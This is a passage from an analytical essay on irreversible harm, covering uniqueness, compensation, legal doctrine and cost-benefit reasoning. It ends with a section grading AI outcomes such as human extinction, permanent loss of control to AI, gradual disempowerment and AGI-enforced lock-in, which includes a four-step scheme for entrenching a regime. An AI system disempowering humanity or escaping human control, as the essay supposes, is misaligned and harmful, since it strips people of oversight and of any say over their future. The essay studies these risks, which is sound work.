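| Goods on which others depend | Varies with the person | Yes, for whatever translation cannot save | Yes, more than any other human loss |

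### Goods valued as particulars

A simple test for this reply is whether an equally good replacement would leave anything to regret. It would leave nothing to regret about losing a snowflake, a banknote or most escargot tongs, but a human death would still be regrettable. Nebel's explanation is that people are worth caring about for their own sakes, and someone who dies too soon has a worse life than they would otherwise have had. Many philosophers hold that nobody is worse off for never having been born. If they are right, creating a new person gives that person no benefit to offset the loss to the one who died.

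The explanation also covers a hermit whom nobody would miss. Westeren's account of relationships would leave the hermit out, but Westeren makes an exception for individual humans and at least some animals, which have value whether or not anyone is attached to them.

For public policy, the class is still very large. It includes every fatal road accident, the deaths of many pets, and perhaps even the loss of a houseplant that a close friend gave Westeren before leaving the country. Westeren thinks policymakers can ignore the houseplant and should give more weight to things that shape the life of a whole community. They should regret a loss less when few people valued the thing or when similar things remain.

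This has an awkward result for languages. As a language loses speakers, fewer people value it, so the reason to protect it weakens just as it nears extinction. The allowance for similar things helps a little, since it favours a language with no living relatives over one with many. Westeren also argues that a traditional way of life can offer future people a connection with earlier generations that a new one cannot. This gives them one reason to prefer it, though they may have better reasons to prefer something else.

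If humanity goes extinct because a disaster kills everyone, each death counts, just as in a smaller disaster. But humanity could also go extinct because everyone stops having children and lives out a full life. Nebel's principle gives people no reason to bring new people into existence, so by that principle, this extinction is a loss only if humanity itself, as distinct from its members, is worth caring about for its own sake.

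Cohen comes close to saying that it is. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he says he would not remove all of humanity's bad traits, partly because they belong to "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". Someone who shares this attitude would regret it if kinder and happier beings replaced humanity, while someone who values people only for the happiness in their lives would welcome the change.

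### The last of its kind

Shooting one elephant out of thousands doesn't end the species, but shooting the last one does. If only the loss of the last member of a kind counts, nearly all everyday breakages are excluded. Taken strictly, though, this rule would protect elephants only once a single one was left, when the species could no longer breed. Westeren cites the philosopher Gwen Bradford for a more gradual version, in which the reason to preserve each remaining object grows as their number falls.

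Languages are a good example for this reply. The critical moment for a language usually comes when children stop learning it, which can be decades before the last speaker dies. Even then the loss may not be final. Hebrew had no native speakers for more than a thousand years, but its texts and its use in worship survived, and people began reviving it as an everyday language in the late nineteenth century. A language that nobody had written down or recorded could not return in this way.

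The reply gives the wrong answer for a single human death, because the roughly eight billion humans who remain are no comfort to the family. Treating each person as the only member of a kind doesn't solve the problem, since the same can be done for each snowflake. We can define kinds as narrowly as we like, just as we can describe an act as narrowly as we like, so being the only member of a kind matters only if there is some reason to care about that kind.

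Westeren does not think a unique set of genes is enough to make a species irreplaceable. Every species has one, so it cannot explain why losing a particular species matters. Westeren would not call a species irreplaceable if another could take over its role in the ecosystem and no community has a relationship with it. Human extinction and the extinction of an obscure beetle would each be the end of a kind, so something else must explain the difference in their importance.

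### Goods on which others depend

Unique losses differ in how much else depends on what is lost. If humanity disappears, so do all languages and all friendships between people, along with any chance that somebody will repair the damage. If a single language disappears, so do its puns, its verse and whatever knowledge its speakers never wrote down, though translators may save some of this beforehand.

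Judging a single death by how much others depended on the person ranks people by their usefulness. Many patients may rely on the only doctor in a remote valley, while nobody relies on a hermit. Rescuers with room for one more person might consider this difference, though many people would object. It doesn't affect whether the death is irreversible, because neither person can be brought back.

Much can also depend on a good that is not unique. A city relies on its power station, but engineers can build another. Westeren similarly argues that a species an ecosystem depends on may be only contingently irreplaceable, meaning that another species could fill its role but might be hard to find or introduce. Uncertainty about which species are essential is a good reason to protect many of them, but that reason is based on option value rather than uniqueness.

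Of the three replies, only the one about particulars gives the right answer for a single death, so it should be the test for which losses count as unique. Scarcity and dependence are better suited to ranking those losses.

### Compensation and prevention

If what people have lost is unique, compensation can't restore it. Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as a wheelchair does for someone who can no longer walk. Ends-displacing compensation helps them pursue different ends that leave them equally well off overall. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that both fail for residents of small island states who lose their homeland, because its value to them is historical, personal and sacred. In some cases, offering other satisfactions may add to the harm. The residents may still need financial compensation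 and have a right to it.

Later payment can't restore unique goods, so there is an extra reason to protect them beforehand. Westeren argues that they should have priority, but not absolute priority, since some replaceable things are worth far more. This priority also depends on someone actually replacing the other things. A family without insurance might sensibly leave the necklace in the fire and save the tools they need to earn a living.

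Even when a policy would clearly destroy something unique, that may not be enough reason to reject it. In some American coal towns, families have mined for generations, and Westeren thinks their way of life has irreplaceable value that no payment would restore. Westeren still thinks the policies that end coal mining are probably unavoidable if countries are to meet climate targets they are morally required to meet.

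Uniqueness also doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would each pay $50 to remove it. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average. Each of them might still refuse to die for $5 million, so the figure is a price for reducing a risk, not for a person. The victim would be irreplaceable, but that doesn't explain why each of them should pay $50 rather than $20 or $500. The same $5 million might instead pay to record a dying language, or buy vaccines that would save several children, each as irreplaceable as that victim.

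## Whether irreversibility matters apart from the size of the harm

Suppose an official has counted everything a harm would destroy, including anything unique, and how long each loss would last. On the amplifier view, irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm larger, so the official has no further reason to care whether the harm is irreversible.

Sunstein finds it tempting "at first glance" to think that irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm larger. The permanent loss of a very small forest with no wildlife, like the loss of a wisdom tooth, hardly calls for a special rule, and neither does a tiny but permanent change in the global temperature. When permanence does matter, it seems to add to the damage. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and Sunstein thinks this is partly because death is final. If irreversibility is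 only "a kind of amplifier", his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle becomes part of his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, or of a milder principle about significant harms.

The example of the wisdom tooth shows that permanence is not enough to justify special caution, but permanence could still matter in itself. If it made losing a tooth 20 per cent worse, the difference would be too small for anyone to notice. A better test is to compare two harms of the same total size, only one of which is permanent.

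### Counting permanence twice

Suppose a marsh is worth 1 million a year to a town, and one project would destroy it permanently. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the permanence formula gives a loss of 50 million. Another project would cost the town just over 3 million a year for twenty years, after which everything would recover. Discounted at the same rate, that loss also comes to 50 million.

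Now an agency adds 20 per cent to the first figure because the loss is permanent. It will pay up to 60 million to save the marsh but only 50 million to prevent the temporary loss. But about 33.5 million of the original 50 million already came from the years after the twentieth, so the agency counts those years twice, once in the valuation and again in the premium. If saving the marsh costs 55 million, the agency will spend 5 million more than the marsh is worth.

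A premium for irreversibility isn't double counting if the valuation left out part of the loss. An agency that looks only twenty years ahead would value the marsh at 16.5 million, about a third of the correct figure. It could triple its estimate, but it would do better to count the missing years directly, since the right multiplier depends on the discount rate and on how long the loss lasts.

An agency that relies on surveys can make the same mistake without noticing. Sunstein reports that American courts have told agencies to count what people would pay to preserve a natural area they will never visit, and what they would pay to keep the option of visiting it. People surveyed about these amounts presumably know that a destroyed wilderness will not come back, so their answers already include the permanence of the loss. An agency that then adds a premium for irreversibility counts that permanence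 twice.

### Irreparable harm in court

Sunstein compares irreversibility to "irreparable harm" in the law of preliminary injunctions, which are orders a court makes before deciding a case. To get one, a plaintiff has to show a likely harm that the final judgment could not put right. The harm also has to be serious.

In *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), Alaska Native villages sought to stop oil companies from exploring offshore, arguing that the government had not properly assessed the effect on the hunting and fishing the villagers lived by. An appeals court sided with them, presuming irreparable damage whenever an agency fails to study environmental effects thoroughly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that presumption. It agreed that environmental injury is often permanent, and said that an injunction would usually follow if such injury was "sufficiently likely". But it found the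 injury in this case "not at all probable", and an injunction would have cost the companies about $70 million that they could never have recovered.

The permanence of the harm therefore did not help the villages' case, because the harm was unlikely to happen. Congress can tell judges to act differently. The Court distinguished an earlier case about a dam that would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act banned such destruction outright, so the judges could not weigh competing interests.

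Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that courts should count only the losses on both sides that a final judgment cannot remedy. Suppose a plaintiff would lose 100 without an injunction but could recover 80 in damages after winning. The defendant would lose 50 with an injunction but would recover 40 from the plaintiff's bond. The court should then compare 20 with 10, weighting each by the probability that the party deserves to win. On this view, irreparability determines which losses count but gives them no extra weight.

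Ignoring repairable harm is not quite the same as giving irreversible harm extra weight, which limits the comparison. The court can ignore the repairable 80 because it can make the defendant pay. A regulator often can't do that, and people who repair flood damage still have to pay for the repairs and wait for them to be finished.

In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Breyer (1989) considered a harm that looked repairable. Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 acres of undeveloped land, and a causeway joining the island to the mainland. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, complained that the environmental study was inadequate. The trial judge refused to grant an injunction halting the work because the state could later remove the causeway and largely restore the site. Breyer set that decision aside because people are reluctant to tear down finished projects, and because the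 law allowed a court to order a new study but not a different decision about the project. Removing the causeway would also damage the clam beds a second time. After Breyer sent the case back, the trial court granted the injunction (ELR, *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, 1989).

A defender of the amplifier view can accept all of this. Breyer created no presumption in favour of injunctions, and he described the harm as an added risk to the environment. A causeway that people could remove but probably won't does more expected damage than one they will remove. Breyer corrected the estimate of that harm but gave it no extra weight for being hard to reverse.

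### Learning before choosing

Option value supports a premium only when the calculation it is added to leaves out later choices, as in the power grid example. Courts can also leave out later choices. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary rulings are distinctive because the court will get to reconsider them, so judges should weigh option value as well as the merits. Bray adds that judges learn from events as well as from the lawyers. Before a new regulation takes effect, the two sides can only offer competing forecasts of disaster, but afterwards the court can observe its effects. Bray therefore warns judges against trying to prevent every harm that might occur before judgment. Although blocking an action preserves options, it can also remove the best source of information about that action.

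The first of Spiekermann's three reasons for avoiding irreversible loss is that it is prudent to keep options open. In his earlier talk, he extends this reason from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about values. Nobody knows which ideas of a good life distant generations will choose, and an irreversible loss may take away something they would have valued. This extension helps with a case that ordinary option value handles badly, in which authorities know every fact about a redwood forest but not what people will want from it in 2300.

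Uncertainty about what later generations will value is a reason to give extra weight to keeping the forest, because they can still clear it if they prefer farmland. It's hard to say how much extra weight, since nobody can find out in time what people in 2300 will value. This uncertainty also doesn't help in choosing between two irreversible changes, because each closes off something that people might later want.

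### Losing the chance to correct mistakes

People have made many technologies safer by using them, seeing what goes wrong and changing the design. In *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, Keating discusses the case of Green, a hospital worker in Wisconsin who wore up to forty pairs of latex gloves in a shift and developed a severe allergy and then asthma. According to evidence at the trial, 5 to 17 per cent of American health care workers were allergic to latex. Doctors had not known that the allergy was possible when Green developed it, and Keating suggests that only wide use over many years could have revealed it.

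The trial-and-error argument for special caution starts from harms that leave nobody able to learn from them. If a technology's first serious failure is also its last, people lose both what it destroys and the chance to make corrections afterwards. An analyst can include the destruction in the estimate of harm, but the missing corrections affect the evidence behind that estimate.

Regulators often want to see a record of injuries before they restrict something. When the first failure would be final, waiting for that record means acting too late, so it makes sense to accept indirect evidence, such as near misses, experiments and theoretical arguments. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of failure is 5 per cent a year, ten years will pass without one about 60 per cent of the time. The need to act before the first failure supports a lower standard of evidence,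 but once the regulator has estimated the probability, it doesn't justify precautions more burdensome than the expected harm.

Defenders of the amplifier view can answer that size alone lowers the standard. Say that restricting a safe product for a year costs 10. Leaving a dangerous one on sale costs 15 if people can stop and reverse the harm after a year, and 190 if they can't. If *p* is the probability that the product is dangerous and *H* is the harm, the regulator should restrict it when

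*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × 10

The regulator then needs a probability above 40 per cent for the reversible harm but only above 5 per cent for the irreversible one. The threshold would also be 5 per cent for a reversible harm of 190.

The answer is correct but incomplete. It may explain much of the appeal of the Rio wording, but the formula needs a value for *p*, and the trial-and-error argument is about how regulators may arrive at one. They can reasonably ask for a record of injuries when a harm of 190 comes in many small instances, but if the harm can happen only once, waiting for that record would rule out acting in time. The size of the harm is the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference that irreversibility makes.

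This argument applies to far fewer harms than the word "irreversible" does. A patient's death from a new drug is permanent, but doctors can still respond to it by protecting other patients. The argument applies when a failure destroys people's ability to respond or strikes everyone at once. When Druzin and colleagues write that humanity may have "only one shot" with advanced AI, they need this argument, because permanence alone would not distinguish the AI risk from the drug death. The argument is weaker if smaller failures give warning of the large one, though a regulator who prevents all the small failures loses those warnings.

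### Victims whom nobody can compensate

The law often allows people to damage property if they pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), which Keating discusses, a shipowner kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The court allowed this but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. Money could make the dock's owner as well off as before.

Nobody can compensate a person who has died. In most of the United States, damages for wrongful death go to relatives and the estate and leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Keating cites figures from New York City for 1984 to 1993, when the average jury verdict was over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for an injury. An economist would say that courts set damages for death too low, so companies take too little care. That complaint is a reason to raise the estimate of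 the harm, but not to give irreversibility separate weight.

Keating goes further and defends two standards in American law that can require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would. The safe-level standard requires regulators to reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. Congress applied it to pesticide residues on food in 1996. The feasibility standard, which is common in workplace safety, requires regulators to reduce a significant risk as far as they can without endangering the industry's long-run health.

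Risking someone's death calls for more caution than the size of the harm alone would justify. Someone who risks damaging a dock can promise to compensate its owner fully, and that promise is part of what makes the risk fair. No one can make that promise to a worker whose life they put at risk, because a dead worker can't be compensated.

However, whether a harm is permanent doesn't determine whether it can be compensated. Money can make up for a permanent loss of income, but not for a wrongful imprisonment that has since ended. Keating's argument also depends on severity, because death and disability take away abilities that people need for almost any plan, while losing a wisdom tooth does not. The premium therefore applies to grave harms that one party imposes on another and cannot compensate for. Many irreversible harms don't fit that description, including most of those that people risk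 for their own benefit.

### Burdens on later generations

Spiekermann's second reason is that people have grounds to care about some goods beyond their own lifetimes. Someone who wants the Great Barrier Reef to outlast them loses something if it dies, even if they never see it. An analyst can include this concern in the value of the reef, so the concern supports a larger estimate of the harm. His third reason, a possible duty to future generations, could support more than a larger estimate, though he says such a duty is hard to spell out.

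Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, tries to explain when irreversibility matters, using the example of two proposed dams, one between France and England and one between Scotland and Norway. The dams would turn the North Sea into a lake that would eventually become freshwater, and would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas. Doorn argues that justice to later generations means preserving their range of options. By this standard, an irreversible change matters less if people can compensate for it or if it creates new opportunities, and more if it reduces later generations' options.

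Doorn prefers to measure harm by people's options rather than their welfare because people adapt to what they have. If the dams ended bird migration over north-western Europe, people born afterwards might never know what they were missing. A study of their satisfaction would find no loss, but Doorn doesn't think this would prove the loss acceptable. Permanent losses are especially easy to overlook in this way because eventually nobody remembers the birds. A better estimate of the harm is part of the remedy, but Doorn also suggests a ceiling on the risks that today's protective projects may pass on to future people. A ceiling is stricter than a premium because nobody can pay to exceed it.

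Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein quotes, argued that later generations will almost certainly be richer, so it "makes no sense" to have the present generation pay for their problems. Doorn answers arguments of this kind by saying that nobody knows what later generations will be able to do, and that counting on their skill unfairly shifts the burden onto them. Each side is right about some losses. A richer generation can rebuild a sea wall, but its wealth won't bring back an extinct bird. The duty to later generations therefore gives irreversibility some weight of its own where wealth cannot replace what they would lose.

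The dams also show that the duty is hard to apply. Groeskamp and Kjellsson, who proposed them, estimate that doing nothing about the rising sea would cost five to ten times as much as protecting the coast or retreating from it. Flooded cities reduce people's options too. A government that wants to preserve options has to compare those it would remove by building the dams with those it would remove by not building them, and Doorn offers no common scale for that. Some burdens on later generations also involve no irreversible loss. Waste that stays dangerous for 500 years and then becomes harmless is imposed on people who never agreed to it, just as an extinction is.

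### The reply from cost-benefit analysis

Defenders of ordinary cost-benefit analysis can say that a complete calculation can already include most of these considerations. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting, indirect evidence changes the probabilities, and people's concern for their descendants changes the valuations. Some critics find it hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss, but Sunstein replies that people do put a price on at least the risk of such a loss. Keating concedes that, within this framework, it is irrational to spend more on preventing a harm than the harm would cost.

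Their strongest argument is that the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. If a rule costs $12 million for each death it prevents, and better road junctions would prevent a death for $4 million, moving the money to the roads would save three people instead of one. Irreversibility doesn't justify keeping the rule, because the three deaths on the roads are as irreversible as the one it prevents. If the regulator adds a premium for irreversibility, it has to add the same premium to each of these deaths, and the roads are still the better use of the money.

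This seems decisive for a ministry that has a fixed budget and can spend it on either. It is weaker against a rule that makes a company protect its own workers. If the regulator relaxes that rule, the $12 million goes to the company's owners or customers rather than to a safer junction. The workers can then object that they bear a risk of death, for which nobody could compensate them, so that other people can save money. A defender of cost-benefit analysis may answer that the government could tax the savings and spend them on the roads, but that would save the three lives only if the government actually did it.

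## Which AI outcomes are irreversible, and in which sense

An AI outcome can be irreversible by one of the four gradings and reversible by another. If a faulty AI system kills a patient, nobody can bring the patient back, but the death takes away very few of society's choices. If a ruler uses AI to make rebellion impossible, the country loses nearly all its political choices, though the regime may fall in thirty years.

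A comparison is fair only if the baseline, the affected party and the time horizon stay the same from one outcome to the next. In the table below, the baseline is society as it was before the harm, the affected party is that society with whatever means it has left, and the horizon is a century. The grades are judgements and follow these standards:

- Restoration cost is high if society could not bring back what it lost at any price it could pay, medium if the work would strain a national budget for years, and low if ordinary budgets would cover it.
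- Recovery time is high if it exceeds a century, medium if it takes between ten and a hundred years, and low if it takes less than ten.
- Loss of options is high if people can no longer choose their society's direction, medium if they lose a whole field of choice, and low otherwise.
- Uniqueness is high if an equally good replacement would still leave something to regret.

The first three columns leave out deaths in the rows for the mass-casualty event and the outage, because almost every large disruption would count as permanent if deaths were included.

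| Outcome | Restoration cost | Recovery time | Loss of options | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | High, since nobody is left to restore anything | High | High | High |
| Survival under permanent loss of control | High, since people lack the power to restore it | High, by definition | High | Disputed |
| A regime entrenched by AI | High for its subjects, low for its ruler | Unknown | High | Varies with what the regime destroys |
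| A mass-casualty event followed by recovery | Medium | Medium | Medium until society recovers | High for each death |
| A long infrastructure outage | Medium | Low | Low | Low, apart from any deaths |
| One wrongful death | High | High | Low for society, total for the victim | High |
| Large-scale loss of jobs and skills | Medium | Medium | Medium, possibly high | Low, apart from crafts that die out |

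Extinction is the only outcome with a high grade in every column. Permanent loss of control comes close, and the outage is the most reversible of the seven. How the other four rank depends on which notion of irreversibility is used. For example, one wrongful death ranks above the loss of millions of jobs on restoration cost, recovery time and uniqueness, but below it on loss of options.

The grades do not measure how bad an outcome is. A single death and the extinction of humanity both rank high on uniqueness, but they do not call for equal precautions.

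### Two definitions of existential catastrophe

People who set extinction and permanent loss of control apart from other harms usually call them existential catastrophes. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a catastrophe as an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines one as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the futures still open to humanity.

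Bostrom's definition of existential risk combines three senses of irreversibility. Annihilation destroys the last of a kind, so it involves uniqueness. Curtailed potential is a loss of options, and the word "permanently" adds recovery time. Ord's definition uses only loss of options, with extinction as the case where none remain.

Neither definition includes the cost of restoration. Suppose people could take back control of their institutions from AI systems only by giving up most of their income for fifty years, and they never choose to. Read literally, Ord's definition doesn't count this as a catastrophe, because people could still reach the better future. Someone who grades harms by restoration cost would put it near the irreversible end, because undoing it is possible but too expensive, just as a town may leave a marsh drained forever because of the cost of restoring it.

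The definitions may also give different results for an AI that kills everyone and then builds a thriving civilisation of its own. If an AI counts as life, intelligent life from Earth would continue, so Bostrom's first condition might not apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies human extinction as existential on the assumption that extinction ends humanity's prospects. It adds that anyone who counts successors as a continuation of humanity would have to say what makes them one, and revise the classification accordingly.

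Both definitions also require the loss to be large, since "drastically" and "destruction" exclude small permanent losses. They exclude a single wrongful death and any disaster from which humanity fully recovers, however many people it kills. That is reasonable for definitions about humanity's future as a whole, but it means "existential" can't be used in place of "irreversible".

### Extinction and replacement civilisations

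The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less final than people assume. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilisation. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time. If no species did so, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. Taking both chances as exactly one half, the probability that some civilisation fills the gap is

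0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

MacAskill therefore suggests that, if one expects such civilisations to be as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it seems when one ignores them. It would still be worth a great deal, but it would mainly affect who occupies our part of the universe and have much less effect on whether anyone does.

The two probabilities are guesses, because only one species on Earth is known to have built a civilisation and nobody can work out from that how often it happens. Even if they are right, they lower the grade for uniqueness only for someone who values civilisation in general. If intelligent descendants of raccoons built cities forty million years from now, every human death and the loss of every human language would be just as regrettable.

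The argument is more awkward for loss of control, because MacAskill thinks AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation. Calling that outcome a loss then requires judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Many people would readily make that judgement, but it is about the value of what comes next and can't be derived from any measure of reversibility.

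### Whether people could take back control

Permanent loss of control is irreversible by definition, but it takes evidence to show whether people who lost control of AI could regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. According to ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, a summary for security professionals, the report describes a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be expensive or even impossible.

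If regaining control of AI is only expensive, a government can prepare by setting aside money, spare equipment and trained staff, but if it is impossible, only prevention helps. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society in an "effectively irreversible" way, even if no AI seizes power. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those who refuse lose out to competitors.

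One argument for irreversibility starts with why bad regimes and institutions have collapsed in the past. States have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people could refuse. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so a movement that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems do the work, the fighting and the persuading, a society can fail its members completely and still function. People would then lose both their influence and the means they have used to regain it before.

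Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Even the fall of the shah's oil-funded government in Iran in 1979 supports their argument, because that government still depended on oil workers. Their strike had cut off much of its income in the months before. A government whose oilfields ran on AI would not have faced that strike.

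They also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food, land and energy because AI-run industries outbid them, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while AI systems make more and more of the decisions that matter. They compare the relative form to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages may reach more people than before while their communities have little power in the states around them. Such a society may have lost few unique goods but most of its options. This is one reason it is open to dispute whether what people lose along with control is unique.

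People disagree about whether humanity's control of its own future is valuable in itself or only for its results. Someone who values it only for its results would not regret losing it to AI systems that governed better than people do, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would regret the loss even if the AI were benevolent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind leave out conflict and organised resistance. In his view, *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and act on it, so trends may branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of AI could itself change what happens, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can lead depositors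 to withdraw their money.

The objection is strongest against the claim that society will drift into disempowerment without resisting. That claim is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that growing economic power could be used to shape both policy and public opinion. They also say people can still intervene now, though nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

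Jedlička's argument is weaker against the claim that the end state would be permanent. Strikes, protests and elections work because someone needs the people who take part, and in the end state nobody would. He also counts lock-in among the mechanisms that could shape the future of AI, and notes that a single catastrophe can permanently change a society's course, so conflict might make outcomes harder to reverse as well as easier. The best reason to doubt that the end state would be permanent is that no society has ever reached it, so the argument that people could not leave it extrapolates from societies that depended on their members to one that would not.

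### How long an entrenched regime could last

Lock-in is a state of society that persists for a very long time because those living in it cannot change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work that people can, would make lock-in technically feasible. MacAskill retells the argument with a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution for ever:

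1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and the army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same aim.

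Past rulers could manage weak versions of the first three steps by writing laws, appointing loyal generals and keeping archives, but they could not consult the original lawmakers once they had died. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such institutions could, with high probability, pursue almost any set of values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be feasible and do not predict that anybody will do it.

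They call a feature of society locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, even if society goes on changing. The usual definition stresses that leaving is impossible, which MacAskill also finds too narrow. A dictator who could change the constitution at any time but never does may keep it in force as long as a machine would. On the relational view, such a regime is irreversible for everyone except the dictator.

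MacAskill adds that a ruler need not be able to hold power for ever at the outset. A government sure of ten years in power can use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each of these stages. After ten stages, 10,230 years have passed, and the chance that it is still in power is

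0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The earlier formula is for a loss with a constant recovery rate, so it would understate the harm here, where the recovery rate falls as the regime grows stronger.

A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in every stage is certain to fall eventually. To last for ever, it has to keep reducing that risk. If the risk halves with each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Whether an entrenched regime is permanent or just very long-lived therefore depends on how fast its risk of falling declines, and nobody has data on that.

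The strongest evidence against lock-in is history, in which almost no regime or set of values has held out against change. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, and yet the ball always settles. He names several causes of past change that AI could remove:

- Rulers die, but digital minds need not. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself, copies of it could have filled the government, the police and the army.
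- Each generation differs from its parents, but people may be able to choose the values of the AI systems they create, and eventually those of their children. A population designed to like its ruler would not need watching.
- New inventions upset the balance of power, but they would stop once society had discovered nearly everything there is to discover.
- Foreign rivals overthrow regimes, but a world government would have none, and rivals might be powerless if defence became much easier than attack.

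The roulette comparison shows only that change can end. A wheel stops because of friction, but removing each cause of change on the list would require a technology that does not exist yet or a political outcome that may never happen. A sceptic can also point out that a ruler who removed only some of these causes would remain exposed to the others. But the sceptic can't simply assume that change will continue as it has in the past, because death and the turnover of generations account for so much of that change.

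MacAskill thinks it fairly likely, though not certain, that something in the lifetimes of people now alive will have extremely persistent effects. His personal estimate, which doesn't come from a model, is that the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes spread) will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He therefore expects most of the uncertainty about the future to remain at the end of the century.

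The table therefore lists the duration of an entrenched regime as unknown. This uncertainty does not justify treating the duration as short, because if there is a serious chance that the regime never ends, most of the expected loss will come from that possibility.

Irreversibility in the sense of uniqueness is different, because the loss of something unique can outlast the regime that destroyed it. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Between 1209 and 1229 it killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. No pope today could order such a crusade, so that power has proved reversible, but Catharism has not come back. A regime that ruled through AI for only thirty years could likewise permanently damage a religion or a language.

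### Irreversibility as a conditional probability

For disasters that begin with a sudden event, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a formal measure. The paper, from October 2026, considers a civilisation-scale catastrophe *C* that AI helps to cause, and an existential endpoint *E*. The endpoint may be human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or permanent disempowerment. Irreversibility is the probability of an endpoint given a catastrophe:

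*I* = P(*E* | *C*)

The total probability of an existential outcome is then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × *I* + P(*E* without *C*)

The last term covers cases such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which may happen without a catastrophe. A low value of *I* is therefore no reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment.

The paper gives no numbers for any of these quantities. *I* expresses what an analyst expects before the outcome is known, and the paper cautions that it is "not a physical measure of irreversibility". Restoration cost and recovery time describe the damage itself. Two analysts could assign different values of *I* to the same disaster because they disagree about how resourceful the survivors would be.

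The measure can also move in a misleading direction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and one catastrophe in ten leads to an existential endpoint. A new safeguard prevents half of the catastrophes from which humanity would recover and a fifth of those that lead to an existential endpoint.

| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe with recovery | 9% | 4.5% |
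| Chance of a catastrophe with an existential endpoint | 1% | 0.8% |
| Irreversibility, *I* | 10% | 15% |

The safeguard has made everyone safer, but it was better at preventing milder catastrophes, so the average catastrophe is now harder to recover from. The paper therefore advises analysts to compare the overall probabilities rather than *I* alone.

The chance of avoiding all three endpoints depends on how often they occur together. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of them after a catastrophe, multiplying these chances gives 73 per cent, which is correct only if the endpoints are independent. If they always occur together, the chance of avoiding all three is 90 per cent, and if no two ever occur together, it is 70 per cent.

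The measure and the table give very different results for a mass-casualty event followed by recovery. Suppose an engineered disease kills four billion people, and the survivors rebuild within sixty years and keep control of their institutions. The disaster counts as recoverable because humanity has avoided every endpoint, but by the standard of uniqueness it has caused four billion irreversible losses. Both statements are true, and anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing engineered diseases needs to know both.

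Recovery, as the paper uses the term, requires only that survivors have enough capacity for a viable human future, not that they recreate today's institutions and technologies. Many languages, cities and traditions could therefore vanish without preventing recovery. Survivors could also recover in one respect and not in another, for instance by rebuilding the power stations but remaining under an AI-run emergency government that never gives up its powers.

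To call a society's collapse irreversible in the paper's sense, one would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. If the society has not recovered after a hundred years, that shows only that recovery takes more than a hundred years. This is enough for a high recovery-time grade in the table, which requires only that the loss last more than a century.

### A ranking of harm types

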